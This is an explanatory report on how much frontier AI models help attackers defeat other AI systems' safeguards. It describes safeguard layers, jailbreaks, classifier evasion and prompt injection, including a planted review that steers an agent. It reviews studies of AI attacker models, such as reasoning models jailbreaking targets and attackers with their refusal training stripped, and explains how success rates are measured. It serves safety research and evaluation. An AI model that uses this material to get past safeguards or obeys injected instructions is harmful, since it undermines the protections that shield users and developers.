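# Do Frontier AI Models Help Attackers Defeat Other AI Systems' Safeguards?

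## What is being attacked, and what uplift means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. They can write software, answer questions about laboratory work and operate web browsers for users, and some of these abilities would be useful to a criminal. The companies that run them therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or obeying hostile instructions. Safeguards sometimes fail, so developers invite people to attack them and report the weaknesses, which is called red-teaming. Since 2022, researchers have also used AI models for red-teaming. The same models could help someone attack safeguards without permission, and how much they would help depends first on which safeguards the attacker faces.

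### The layers around a deployed model

No large developer relies on a single safeguard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three kinds for GPT-6 Astra: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and slower work to detect and disrupt misuse afterwards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar set of layers around Claude Fable 5 and calls it "defense in depth". Each layer misses some attacks, and developers hope that few will get past all of them.

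Refusal training works on the model itself. The developer trains it on examples of refusals, or rewards it for declining requests that break the rules, until it declines such requests by default. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats it as an open question whether such methods can be made to hold up reliably. More recently, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one in twelve for the other layers to catch.

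A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one way to build them. The developer lists which kinds of content are acceptable (recipes for mustard) and which are not (recipes for mustard gas), has a language model generate many examples of both, and trains the classifiers on them. In early 2025, 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against a Claude model without classifiers. With classifiers, 4.4% succeeded, and the system used about 24% more compute.

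Cost shapes the design of this layer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a second language model to check every exchange could double the bill. Their team at Google DeepMind instead used a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the internal activity the main model already produces, and called in a full language model only for doubtful cases. On cyber-attack requests, the pair consulted the expensive model less than 10% of the time and missed fewer attacks than that model did alone. But the pair did little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Developers can also make a system safer by accepting some annoyance to users. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

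Judging one exchange at a time misses anything that looks harmful only in combination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a user can assemble a harmful workflow from individually permissible steps spread over several sessions or accounts. Monitoring across conversations looks for such patterns, but it needs records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says this is why the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, a policy it says has hurt it somewhat with those customers. This monitoring often comes too late to stop the first bad answer, but it gives the company reason to suspect an account.

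Developers can act on that suspicion by banning the account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that might temporarily suspend an account after repeated suspicious requests, then issue a warning, then ban it, with a human reviewer reporting the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. There are milder penalties too. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and Anthropic can switch off a particular tool for an account that shows signs of misuse.

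Refusal training and classifiers determine how likely any one attempt is to succeed, while monitoring and bans limit how many attempts an attacker gets. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* makes a related distinction between system safeguards, which stop someone with access from eliciting harmful behaviour, and access safeguards, which stop attackers from getting access. It adds maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective as new attacks appear. For example, Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that pays bounties for jailbreaks and retrains its models against them every 24 hours. Of these safeguards, only refusal training comes with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

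### Jailbreaks, classifier evasion and prompt injection

Suppose the owner of a cooking assistant has, for reasons of his own, forbidden it to give out mustard recipes.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. The user controls the input, and the safeguard that fails is the model's training to refuse. For example, a user might find a wording that gets the assistant to give a recipe it was trained to withhold.

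In classifier evasion the user again controls the input, but the filter fails instead of the model. For example, the owner has added a classifier to block any answer about mustard, but it mistakes a mustard recipe for a salad dressing recipe and lets it through. An attacker usually needs both failures at once against a deployed system, because the attack fails if either the model refuses or the filter blocks the answer. People use "jailbreak" both for defeating the bare model and for defeating the whole system, and the success rates can differ enormously, as the 86% and 4.4% above show. OpenAI's jailbreak scores in the Astra system card, for instance, are for the model without its production classifiers.

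A prompt injection is a hostile instruction that a third party puts in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. For example, an agent looking for somewhere to have lunch reads a page of reviews, one of which tells it to recommend a certain café, and the agent obeys. The attack exploits a failure of the training that should teach a model to treat such text as information, not as instructions to follow. Banning the user would be pointless because the user is innocent. OpenAI also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the developer's or operator's instructions, but this belongs with jailbreaks because the user controls the input.

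A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow one works for a few. Sources differ on how wide the range must be. OpenAI requires a universal jailbreak to succeed across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Clymer and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which it must turn any question into an input that gets the answer an unprotected model would have given. In a bug-bounty programme on a prototype of its classifiers, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

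Reach matters because serious harm tends to take many steps. OpenAI says it worries less about a single biological answer getting past one layer, on the hypothesis that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting to make progress. Anthropic said it aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive to produce, since it did not think it could prevent them all. People can also disagree about whether a result counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced that Fable 5 had provided useful information on several sensitive topics. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems.

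### How language models became attackers

At first people wrote the attacks by hand. In February 2022 Perez, Huang and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, write half a million questions for a chatbot built on Gopher itself, while a smaller model judged the replies. About 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply. Further training of the attacker raised that above 40% but made the questions much less varied, and one of the trained versions matched paid human adversaries in both difficulty and variety. The chatbot had little more than a written prompt to keep it polite, so it was easier to attack than a model with modern safeguards. In September 2022 a widely cited post by Simon Willison described prompt injection against GPT-3. By 2024 *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* had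 used an ordinary chat model to produce about 128,000 test questions. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the later shift from models that write single prompts to agents that plan, remember and use tools. In April 2026 *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* showed that a model with safety training of its own can become an effective red-teamer. OpenAI now trains its products against an in-house attacker, which it described in *GPT-Red* (2026).

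### What counts as uplift

Uplift is the improvement an attacker gets from a tool over the best alternative available without it. The same help from a model can therefore provide serious uplift or none, depending on the alternatives. Anthropic illustrates this in a draft framework for grading the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, using Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. It would be serious if a jailbreak got a model to find the flaw just before anyone else could, but the framework scores the gain from finding it today at zero because every scanner detects it.

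Anthropic published the draft after a real case raised the same question. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide for more than two weeks. According to Anthropic's own tests, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, bypassing the safeguards provided no uplift. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others with access to those models to check.

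*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures uplift as the share of malicious tasks an attacker completes with a strong, safeguarded model minus the share that a weak model without safeguards completes. Tasks easy enough for the weak model therefore show no uplift, however badly the strong model's safeguards perform.

All of these examples concern the help a jailbroken model gives. An attacker model helps one step earlier, with getting past the safeguard, so its uplift needs to be measured against its own baseline, such as a skilled person, a published jailbreak, or an older or open-weight model. A tool might give a large uplift in breaking safeguards but almost none in what the attacker can do afterwards.

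Four measures of the gain are common: the attack success rate, and the money, time and expertise the attacker saves. The success rate, the most common of these, is the share of attempts (or of harmful requests) that a human or machine judge records as successes, though judges make mistakes. OpenAI uses a similar list when it asks whether Astra reduces "the expertise, time, cost, or operational effort" of a cyber-attack. Anthropic's framework separately scores two kinds of expertise, skill in the harmful field and skill in handling language models. An attacker model mainly replaces the second, so someone who knows a lot about computer intrusion but nothing about jailbreaks might gain more from it than an experienced jailbreaker would.

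Clymer and colleagues show how time saved becomes risk. They define uplift as the risk with the AI assistant available minus the risk without it. Risk is the expected number of attempts a year, times the damage from a successful one, times the chance of success, averaged over how long people are prepared to keep trying. Safeguards enter as a delay:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes r requests at Q a day spends r/Q days on them. Safeguards add E(r) days of looking for ways around them. After r/Q + E(r) days, the attacker's chance of success, p_post, equals the chance, p_pre, that someone with an unprotected model has after r/Q days.

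An attacker model would reduce E(r), the time spent evading safeguards. In an invented example, a task takes 60 requests at 3 a day, or 20 days of work, plus 100 days of evasion. If an attacker model cuts the evasion to 25 days, the total falls from 120 days to 45. This changes nothing if everyone with bad intentions gives up within a month, but if many would persist for two months, it gives them a real chance where they would otherwise have failed. The paper describes this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time a task takes. Even so, it shows why a success rate alone is not enough to judge how dangerous an attacker model is.

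### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments about AI attackers often slide between three claims.

- AI can break safeguards.
- Stronger AI breaks them more often.
- Access to the strongest AI changes what real attackers achieve.

One well-documented success is enough to show that AI can break safeguards. To show that stronger AI does so more often, researchers must vary only the attacker model and keep the target model, the number of tries and the judge fixed. They often plot the results against the capability gap, which is the difference in general ability between the attacker and target models on a common benchmark. To show that access to the strongest AI changes what real attackers achieve, researchers must compare it with whatever the attackers would have used instead, test it against the full stack of safeguards, including bans, and assess whether the help the attackers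 obtain is useful.

Stronger models could defeat safeguards more often in the laboratory without giving real attackers any more help, because a cheap tool can also succeed with enough tries. Conversely, a model that only matched a human expert's success rate would show no advantage in an experiment comparing those rates, but it might give that expert's skill to thousands of people who lack it.

### Why the number of tries matters

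Suppose attacker A succeeds on 2% of tries and attacker B on 10%, and that tries are independent. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Tries allowed | Attacker A | Attacker B | B's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 8 |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 31 |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | 55 |
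| 200 | 98% | nearly 100% | 2 |

B is five times as likely to succeed on a single try. Its lead in percentage points grows until about the nineteenth try, then shrinks almost to nothing by the two-hundredth. B's advantage therefore depends on how many tries the defender allows. If a developer bans accounts after a handful of suspicious requests, B is much more likely to succeed than the other attacker, but both will succeed if the developer lets anyone keep trying all day.

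Whatever limit the defender sets, though, A still needs 50 tries on average for a first success and B needs 10. The difference won't matter if a try costs a fraction of a cent. But it may decide whether the attack is worth starting if every few tries use up an account and each new account requires a new identity.

In practice, tries are seldom independent. B's 10% could mean that it always succeeds on one request in ten and never on the other nine, in which case 200 tries on each request would still give 10%. An attacker that learns from its failures does better than the formula predicts, and a defender that patches between tries lowers the attacker's chances. A success rate therefore means little without the number of tries. OpenAI gives that number for prompt injection. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%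 against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If those attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, the chance of success on a single try would be roughly 0.6% against Astra and 2.1% against Sol, which would make both models look nearly safe.

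## Experiments that compare stronger and weaker attacker models

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of whether stronger AI breaks safeguards more often, using more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. A revised version appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

### Six hundred pairings

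The attackers were 22 open-weight models: seven from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, seven from Meta's Llama 3, three from Llama 2, three from Mistral and two Vicuna models. They ranged from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The targets were the same 22 models plus seven closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most companies' models refuse to write jailbreaks, so Panfilov and colleagues removed the attacker models' refusal training to make the experiment measure skill rather than willingness. They did not change the target models' training, and they gave every target the same cautious instructions.

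Each attacker then tried to get answers to 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. It could try each request up to 25 times with each of four published attack methods, though the researchers did not run every method on every pair. A separate judge model scored all the replies afterwards. A request counted as a success if any try worked, and each pair's score came from its most successful method, so the scores measure how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

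The researchers measured the attackers' general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. The attackers scored between 15% and 62%, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Removing their refusal training changed no score by more than about four points.

More capable models were better attackers, with average success across the targets rising almost linearly with the attacker's exam score. The paper reports a rank correlation above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the two orderings. The researchers also tried one of the four methods on a second set of 50 requests, all unambiguously harmful. Success rates went up, and the rank correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the same method and model pairs on the original requests. The trend therefore held on new requests, but it was weaker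 for a single method than for the best result from all four.

More capable models were also harder targets. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against each target fell gradually as the target's exam score approached 62%, the best attacker's score, and quickly above that. A simple curve accounted for 83% of the variation after the researchers excluded four early Llama models that resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted.

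Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their exam scores in what the paper calls social sciences, which include health, psychology and philosophy, and less strongly with their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion, though they add that a correlation cannot establish this and that a multiple-choice exam does not measure persuasiveness. Another possible explanation is that the technical scores are less reliable, which would weaken their correlation with jailbreaking success. The open-weight models had to answer without working through the questions first, which is probably a bigger handicap in chemistry than in psychology. Their technical scores also look unstable, since one Qwen model's chemistry score rose by 18 points when the researchers removed its refusal training.

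### The capability-gap curve

Panfilov and colleagues then predict attack success from the capability gap. Subtracting one exam score from the other would measure this gap inconsistently, because a ten-point difference means more near the top of the scale. A model that improves from 20% to 30% eliminates one in eight of its mistakes, while one that improves from 89% to 99% eliminates ten in eleven.

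The researchers therefore convert each score to log-odds. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). If the target scores 60%, its odds of getting a question right are 1.5 to 1, and its log-odds are 0.41. An attacker that scores 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39, so the gap is 1.39 − 0.41, or about +0.98. An attacker that scores 50% has even odds and log-odds of zero, so its gap is about −0.41.

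They convert the attack success rate, s, in the same way and fit a straight line for each target:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = k × gap + b

The slope k measures how much a wider gap helps the attacker, and the constant b sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve, flat near 0% and 100% and steep in between.

For the median target, excluding the four early Llama models, the paper reports k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which would mean that an equally able attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests. These values are inconsistent with the paper's table of results by target. With the same four models excluded, 19 of the 23 values of b in the table are positive. The median b is +1.23 and the median slope is 1.45, which would put an equally able attacker's success rate at about 77%.

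| Attacker's score (target scores 60%) | Gap | Success with the paper's median line | Success with the medians from its table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.98 | 71% | 93% |
| 60% | 0 | 31% | 77% |
| 50% | −0.41 | 18% | 66% |

The table covers fewer attack methods than the main analysis, but that should make its success rates lower, not higher. It also fits better with the paper's statement that an attacker is highly effective as long as it at least matches the target. Both versions slope upwards, so the direction of the trend is not in doubt. What they disagree about is how safe a target is from an attacker slightly weaker than itself, which is exactly what someone would want the curve for. (No attacker in the study scored anywhere near 80%, so the first row is only an illustration.)

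The lines fit the data fairly well on average. R², the share of the variation in success that a line accounts for, averaged 0.64 across the targets in log-odds and 0.60 in ordinary percentages. The fit was much worse for the closed reasoning models, which most resemble today's products. R² was 0.47 in log-odds and 0.29 in percentages for o3, and 0.47 and 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every closed target had a higher exam score than every attacker, so the lines for closed targets can't reliably predict how an attacker would do against a target it equals or surpasses.

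Two modelling choices also call for some caution. The researchers counted asking the harmful question directly as an extra attacker with the ability of a random guesser. Targets usually refuse such questions, so this extra point tends to lower the bottom end of each line and make the line steeper. The researchers also tried other definitions of the gap, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores did very slightly better than log-odds (0.66 versus 0.62). They chose log-odds because they expect it to work better near the top of the scale, where they had few models to test it on.

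The paper uses the median line to forecast that human red-teamers will succeed less and less often as models improve. The forecast assumes that a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. I would not put much weight on it, because it treats a person as equivalent to a language model with the same score and depends on the doubtful value of b.

### What the 97% figure counts

All of those attackers were weaker than the closed models they targeted. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, *Nature Communications*, February 2026) used attackers much closer to their targets in ability and reported an "overall jailbreak success rate" of 97.14%.

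The four attackers were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets about each of 70 harmful requests, for a total of 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies. Three AI judges scored every reply from 0 to 5, reserving 5 for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. The judges' average scores agreed closely with the researchers' own scores on a sample of 100 replies.

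The 97.14% is 68 requests out of 70. A request counted if any of the four attackers got a top score for it from any of the nine targets, so one success in 36 conversations was enough. If each conversation had an independent 9.4% chance of success, the expected result would be the same 97%. Single replies succeeded much less often, with the share given a top score ranging from 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for requests about cybercrime. The 97% therefore fairly measures how many of these requests someone could get answered with all four attackers and a free choice of target, but not the chance that a given attacker breaks a given target.

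The results for each attacker also combine all nine targets.

| Attacker | Requests with a top score from at least one target | Average score over all replies (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 |

The 90% for DeepSeek-R1 cannot be the share of its conversations that succeeded, because three of the nine targets resisted all four attackers on most requests. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to only 2.9% of requests (two of 70), Llama 3.1 70B to 33%, and o4-mini to 34%. The highest rates were 61% for GPT-4o, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. The choice of target therefore mattered at least as much as the attacker.

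Hagendorff and colleagues ran two control experiments. In the first, they put the 70 requests directly to the targets. Average scores were very low, and even the most compliant target, DeepSeek-V3, gave a top-scoring reply to only three requests, which shows that the attackers had an effect. In the second, they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on ten of the requests. Only four of the 900 replies it got from targets received the top score, and the average score was 0.89. The researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate.

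That comparison is suggestive because DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of V3, but it involves only one non-reasoning attacker. Reasoning alone also did not guarantee a stronger attacker, since Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model and its average of 0.55 was below that of DeepSeek-V3. It often gave away its plans or lost track of which side it was on. The attackers were less autonomous than the paper's title implies, because they needed detailed instructions from the researchers. A brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem to work.

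The paper warns of an "alignment regression", in which each more capable generation of models erodes the safeguards of earlier ones. The experiment did not test this. It compared four attackers without measuring their general ability, and it did not include a series of older and newer models that could show a trend.

### Ability or something else

Attacker models that differ in ability usually also differ in who made them, when they were made, how often they refuse to attack, and how much effort their makers put into safety. Any of these differences could produce a correlation between ability and attack success.

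Each target's exam score is fixed, so the capability gap for any one target changes only when the attacker changes. We therefore cannot use a line for that target to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the attacker's ability alone. Testing whether the target's ability matters requires comparing different targets, but they also differ in their safety training.

The fits that Panfilov and colleagues publish can be used to calculate how often an attacker with an exam score of 50% would succeed against each target. In the Qwen2.5 family, it would succeed on about 96% of requests against the smallest model and 85% against the largest. In the Llama 3 family, it would succeed on about 63% against a model with one billion parameters and 65% against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Within a family, more capable targets were slightly harder to break or no harder at all. Differences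 between families could be much larger. The same attacker would succeed on about 7% of requests against the smallest Llama 2, which scores 21% on the exam, and 92% against a Qwen2.5 model that scores 56%. The Llama 2 line fits the data poorly, but the gap is far too large for the poor fit to explain.

This makes the sharp drop against more capable targets harder to interpret. Every target that scored well above the best attacker was a closed model from a large company, so the effect of high ability is hard to separate from that of commercial safety work. The exam scores may not be comparable either. The researchers tested the open-weight models themselves, without letting them work through the questions before answering, but took the closed models' scores from developers and an outside benchmarking company. If those tests were run under more favorable conditions, the scores would overstate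 the closed models' lead.

Later experiments also find that an attack's success depends heavily on the target's training. In *ACEA* (2026), a testing arena for attacking and defending models, the same attacker facing the same defence succeeded in 21 of 30 rounds with one target and in none with another. Hagendorff and colleagues found that a safety reminder attached to every message cut DeepSeek-R1's successes to five in 900 messages. Among deployed models, capability is a poor predictor of robustness against prompt injection. *INFUSE* (2026) found GPT-5 easier to compromise than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that model family and training mattered more than capability.

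The more capable attackers also tend to be newer. The Llama 2 and Vicuna models date from 2023 and have low exam scores, while the best attackers came out in late 2024 or early 2025. By then the internet had much more writing about jailbreaks for models to learn from, so newer models might attack better for that reason alone. One way to check would be to compare attackers with similar scores but different release dates. Llama 2 70B and Qwen2.5 1.5B both score just over 30%, although the Llama model is more than 40 times larger and over a year older. If general ability determines attack success, they should be about equally good attackers. The 22 attackers also come from only five families, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

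Panfilov and colleagues controlled for attackers' willingness better than most, by removing refusal training, but the procedure worked badly on the smallest models, some of which became incoherent. The researchers counted a failure whenever an attacker produced no usable attempt. This is reasonable, since a model that cannot follow instructions is a bad attacker, but it means that part of the slope comes from models that could barely do the task. That part tells us little about the difference between two highly competent models. Hagendorff and colleagues did not control for willingness. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue after detecting that a jailbreak had worked, while Grok 3 Mini kept requesting more. This helps explain why R1 came first on one measure and Grok on the other.

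Panfilov and colleagues also didn't run every method with every attacker. To save money, they left the least capable attackers out of one method and, against closed targets, ran another with only the most capable. They scored each attacker-target pair by its best result across all methods, so stronger attackers sometimes had more chances to succeed. Each attacker also graded its own attempts during the attack, which could have given stronger models a second advantage. But when the researchers kept the attacker fixed and changed the grader, success over 25 tries barely changed.

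An attacker's success also depends on factors other than general ability. Perez and colleagues made their 2022 attacker far more successful through further training, without changing its size. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may miss a jump of this kind. The effect of training is also why OpenAI, in *GPT-Red*, compares its specially trained attacker with an ordinary GPT-5.5 that has the same tools.

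Even after all these corrections, an attacker model's ability very likely makes some difference. The correlation is strong across a wide range of models, it held up on a second set of requests, and a model that cannot follow a conversation is unlikely to steer it well. The evidence is much weaker on whether this trend continues among the best models. Frontier models now score close to the top of MMLU-Pro, where scores of 88% and 90% correspond to a gap of only 0.2, which may reflect flawed questions as much as ability.

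### Newer attackers

Several experiments from 2026 use more recent attackers, but too few of them to plot a curve. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including itself. The 945 battles covered 21 scenarios, mostly prompt injections and attempts to extract private information, and each battle allowed up to 15 rounds. The attackers won 7.9% of battles against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. If the battles had ended after one round, the attackers would have won 0%, 0% and 1%, so a single-attempt test would have shown almost no difference between these models as attackers or as defenders.

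Some attackers succeeded more often than others. Jain and colleagues count the distinct successful inputs that each attacker found, and the totals imply that the best attacker against Opus won 15 of its 105 battles (14%), while the other two together won 10 of 210 (5%). Against GPT-5.4 the best won 15% and the others 7%, and against Gemini the best won 23% and the others 14%. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the differences, because the best attacker is chosen after the results are known. Even so, the choice of attacker among current models seems to matter. It is less clear that general ability explains the differences, since some attackers may have refused more often, a limitation that Jain and colleagues mention.

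Their results also show why a single capability gap cannot fully predict whether attacks succeed. The same three models attacked Opus and Gemini in two scenarios. When the target had to protect a password, Opus failed in 30 of 60 follow-up battles and Gemini in three. When the target had to assess a submitted paper, Opus failed in none of 60 and Gemini in 26.

The software that directs a model can matter as much as the model. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which every team had to use the same small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, but could write its own program to direct it. Success rates differed by 23 percentage points between the attacking programs. When two attackers run on different software, a difference in their success rates could therefore easily come from better engineering rather than a better model.

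What an attacker knows about its target also matters. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents against six recent models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It blocked over 85% of attacks from the most capable model when that model had detailed inside information about the guardrail's rules, and over 90% when the model had less information. These are the developers' figures for their own product, but they suggest that a strong model does not fully make up for a lack of inside information.

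*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) provides the most direct support for a link between current models' general ability and their skill as attackers. It found that Gemini 4 Argon was a better attacker than weaker models when all of them attacked Argon, and it suggests that this skill goes with ability at other cybersecurity tasks. If so, Panfilov and colleagues' emphasis on social science may not carry over from jailbreaks to prompt injection.

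Testers also upgrade their attacker models, which makes it harder to compare results over time. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated attacks on a common set of 7,826 harmful requests. The most effective kind of attack succeeded on 5.0% of them against Fable 5 and 8.8% against its successor, Fable 5.1. The tests of Fable 5.1 used a different attacker model, so the increase could equally be due to that change or to Fable 5.1 being easier to jailbreak.

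## Whether a counted success is a real one

Every comparison in the previous section relies on attack success rates. To measure one, researchers choose a set of harmful requests, the number of tries the attacker gets at each, and a judge to assess the replies. A request usually counts as a success if the judge accepts at least one reply to it.

Any of these choices can change the rate, even with the same attacker and target. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens some published comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

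### Requests and tries

Some collections of "harmful" requests include questions that any model ought to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that another team had written to break AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. When the other team put the requests to various models without any jailbreak, between 31% and 52% succeeded, depending on the model. That team had reported its highest success rates against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%, for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that of the ten requests in that category, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Such requests make it harder to tell weak attackers from strong ones, because both get credit for answers the target would have given anyway. Hagendorff and colleagues guarded against this by first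 making every request directly, which almost never worked.

The number of tries can matter more than the method. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new method scored 89% when counting the best of 392 replies to each request, while an older one scored 31% from a single reply. A method that works only 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

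Simply repeating a harmful request can be enough to get an answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to the small model Llama 2 7B. None succeeded when sent once. When each was sent 100 times, half succeeded, according to a judge model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. From their own informal reading, the researchers put the figure at about 42%. An attacker model that scored 50% against this target in 100 tries would therefore have done no better than repeating the requests.

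Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attack methods by changing the rules. Against another small model, the first method beat the second by 64% to 32% when it could draw up to 25 replies per request and the second only one. With a limit of five replies each, the second method won by 66% to 16%. The new rules also cut the number of starting points for the first method's search, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a reader who saw only the success rates from one version would have been wrong about which method did better in the other.

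### The judge

The crudest way to judge an attack is to search the reply for stock refusal phrases and count a success if there are none. Some researchers instead use a classifier trained on human ratings, or ask a general language model to score the reply against written criteria. Nguyen and colleagues tried all three on eight attack methods and three small target models. One method scored 96.0% with the phrase search, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the language model, falling from first place to last. When the researchers read 50 of that method's replies from one target, they found that 31 merely restated the request. The phrase search counts these replies as successes because they contain no refusal.

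Another method scored 37% with the language model and zero with the classifier, so the language model was not always the strictest judge. The study is small, and nobody had checked its language-model judge against independent human labels. Even so, differences this large make success rates from two papers with different judges incomparable unless someone rescores the same replies.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, checked two automated judges by hand, the safety classifier Granite Guardian and the classifier that comes with HarmBench. The study made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests against one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and both judges scored all four million replies. Biroli then labelled 500 replies without seeing the judges' verdicts, left out 37 unclear ones, and weighted the results to represent the full set.

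| | Granite Guardian | HarmBench classifier | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted successes that were harmful | 14% | 79% | 88% |
| Known harmful replies caught | 85% | 30% | 15% |
| Requests with a counted success in 10,000 tries | 400 of 400 | 395 of 400 | 361 of 400 |

"Known" harmful replies are the roughly 29,000 that at least one judge flagged. The judges probably missed others, because three of 96 replies that both had passed as harmless were harmful. Both judges passed 3.8 million replies in total, and 3% of those would be nearly 120,000. An estimate based on three cases is imprecise, with a margin of error from 1% to 9%, but even the low end would mean that the two judges together missed more harmful replies than they caught. The study also cut every reply off after roughly 70 words, so the figures may not apply to full-length answers.

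Only 14% of the replies that Granite Guardian flagged as harmful were actually harmful, because harmful replies were so rare. It wrongly flagged only about 4% of the harmless replies, but these false alarms still outnumbered its correct flags six to one.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports more encouraging results from testing six common judging methods on two sets of human-labelled replies, 730 in total. The best method agreed with the labels 92% of the time on one set and 95% on the other, and it wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failures as successes. Its inventors also built the first set, but it ranked first on both. Its false-alarm rates are no better than Granite Guardian's. It did well because real successes were common, making up 22% of the second set.

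Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula that connects these numbers. If s is the true success rate per reply, c the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts, then on average

measured rate = c × s + f × (1 − s)

Mu's figures for the best method on the second set imply that c is about 92% and f is about 4%. The table shows what would happen if the same judge assessed attacks that seldom work.

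| True success rate | Measured rate | Counted successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 23% | 87% |
| 5% | 8.4% | 55% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 19% |

If one attacker really succeeds 5% of the time and another 1%, the first is five times as good but would look less than twice as good. A judge's mistakes therefore tend to hide a stronger attacker's advantage against well-protected targets, where real successes are rare. Judge error is thus less likely to have produced the upward trend that Panfilov and colleagues found, and may even have flattened it.

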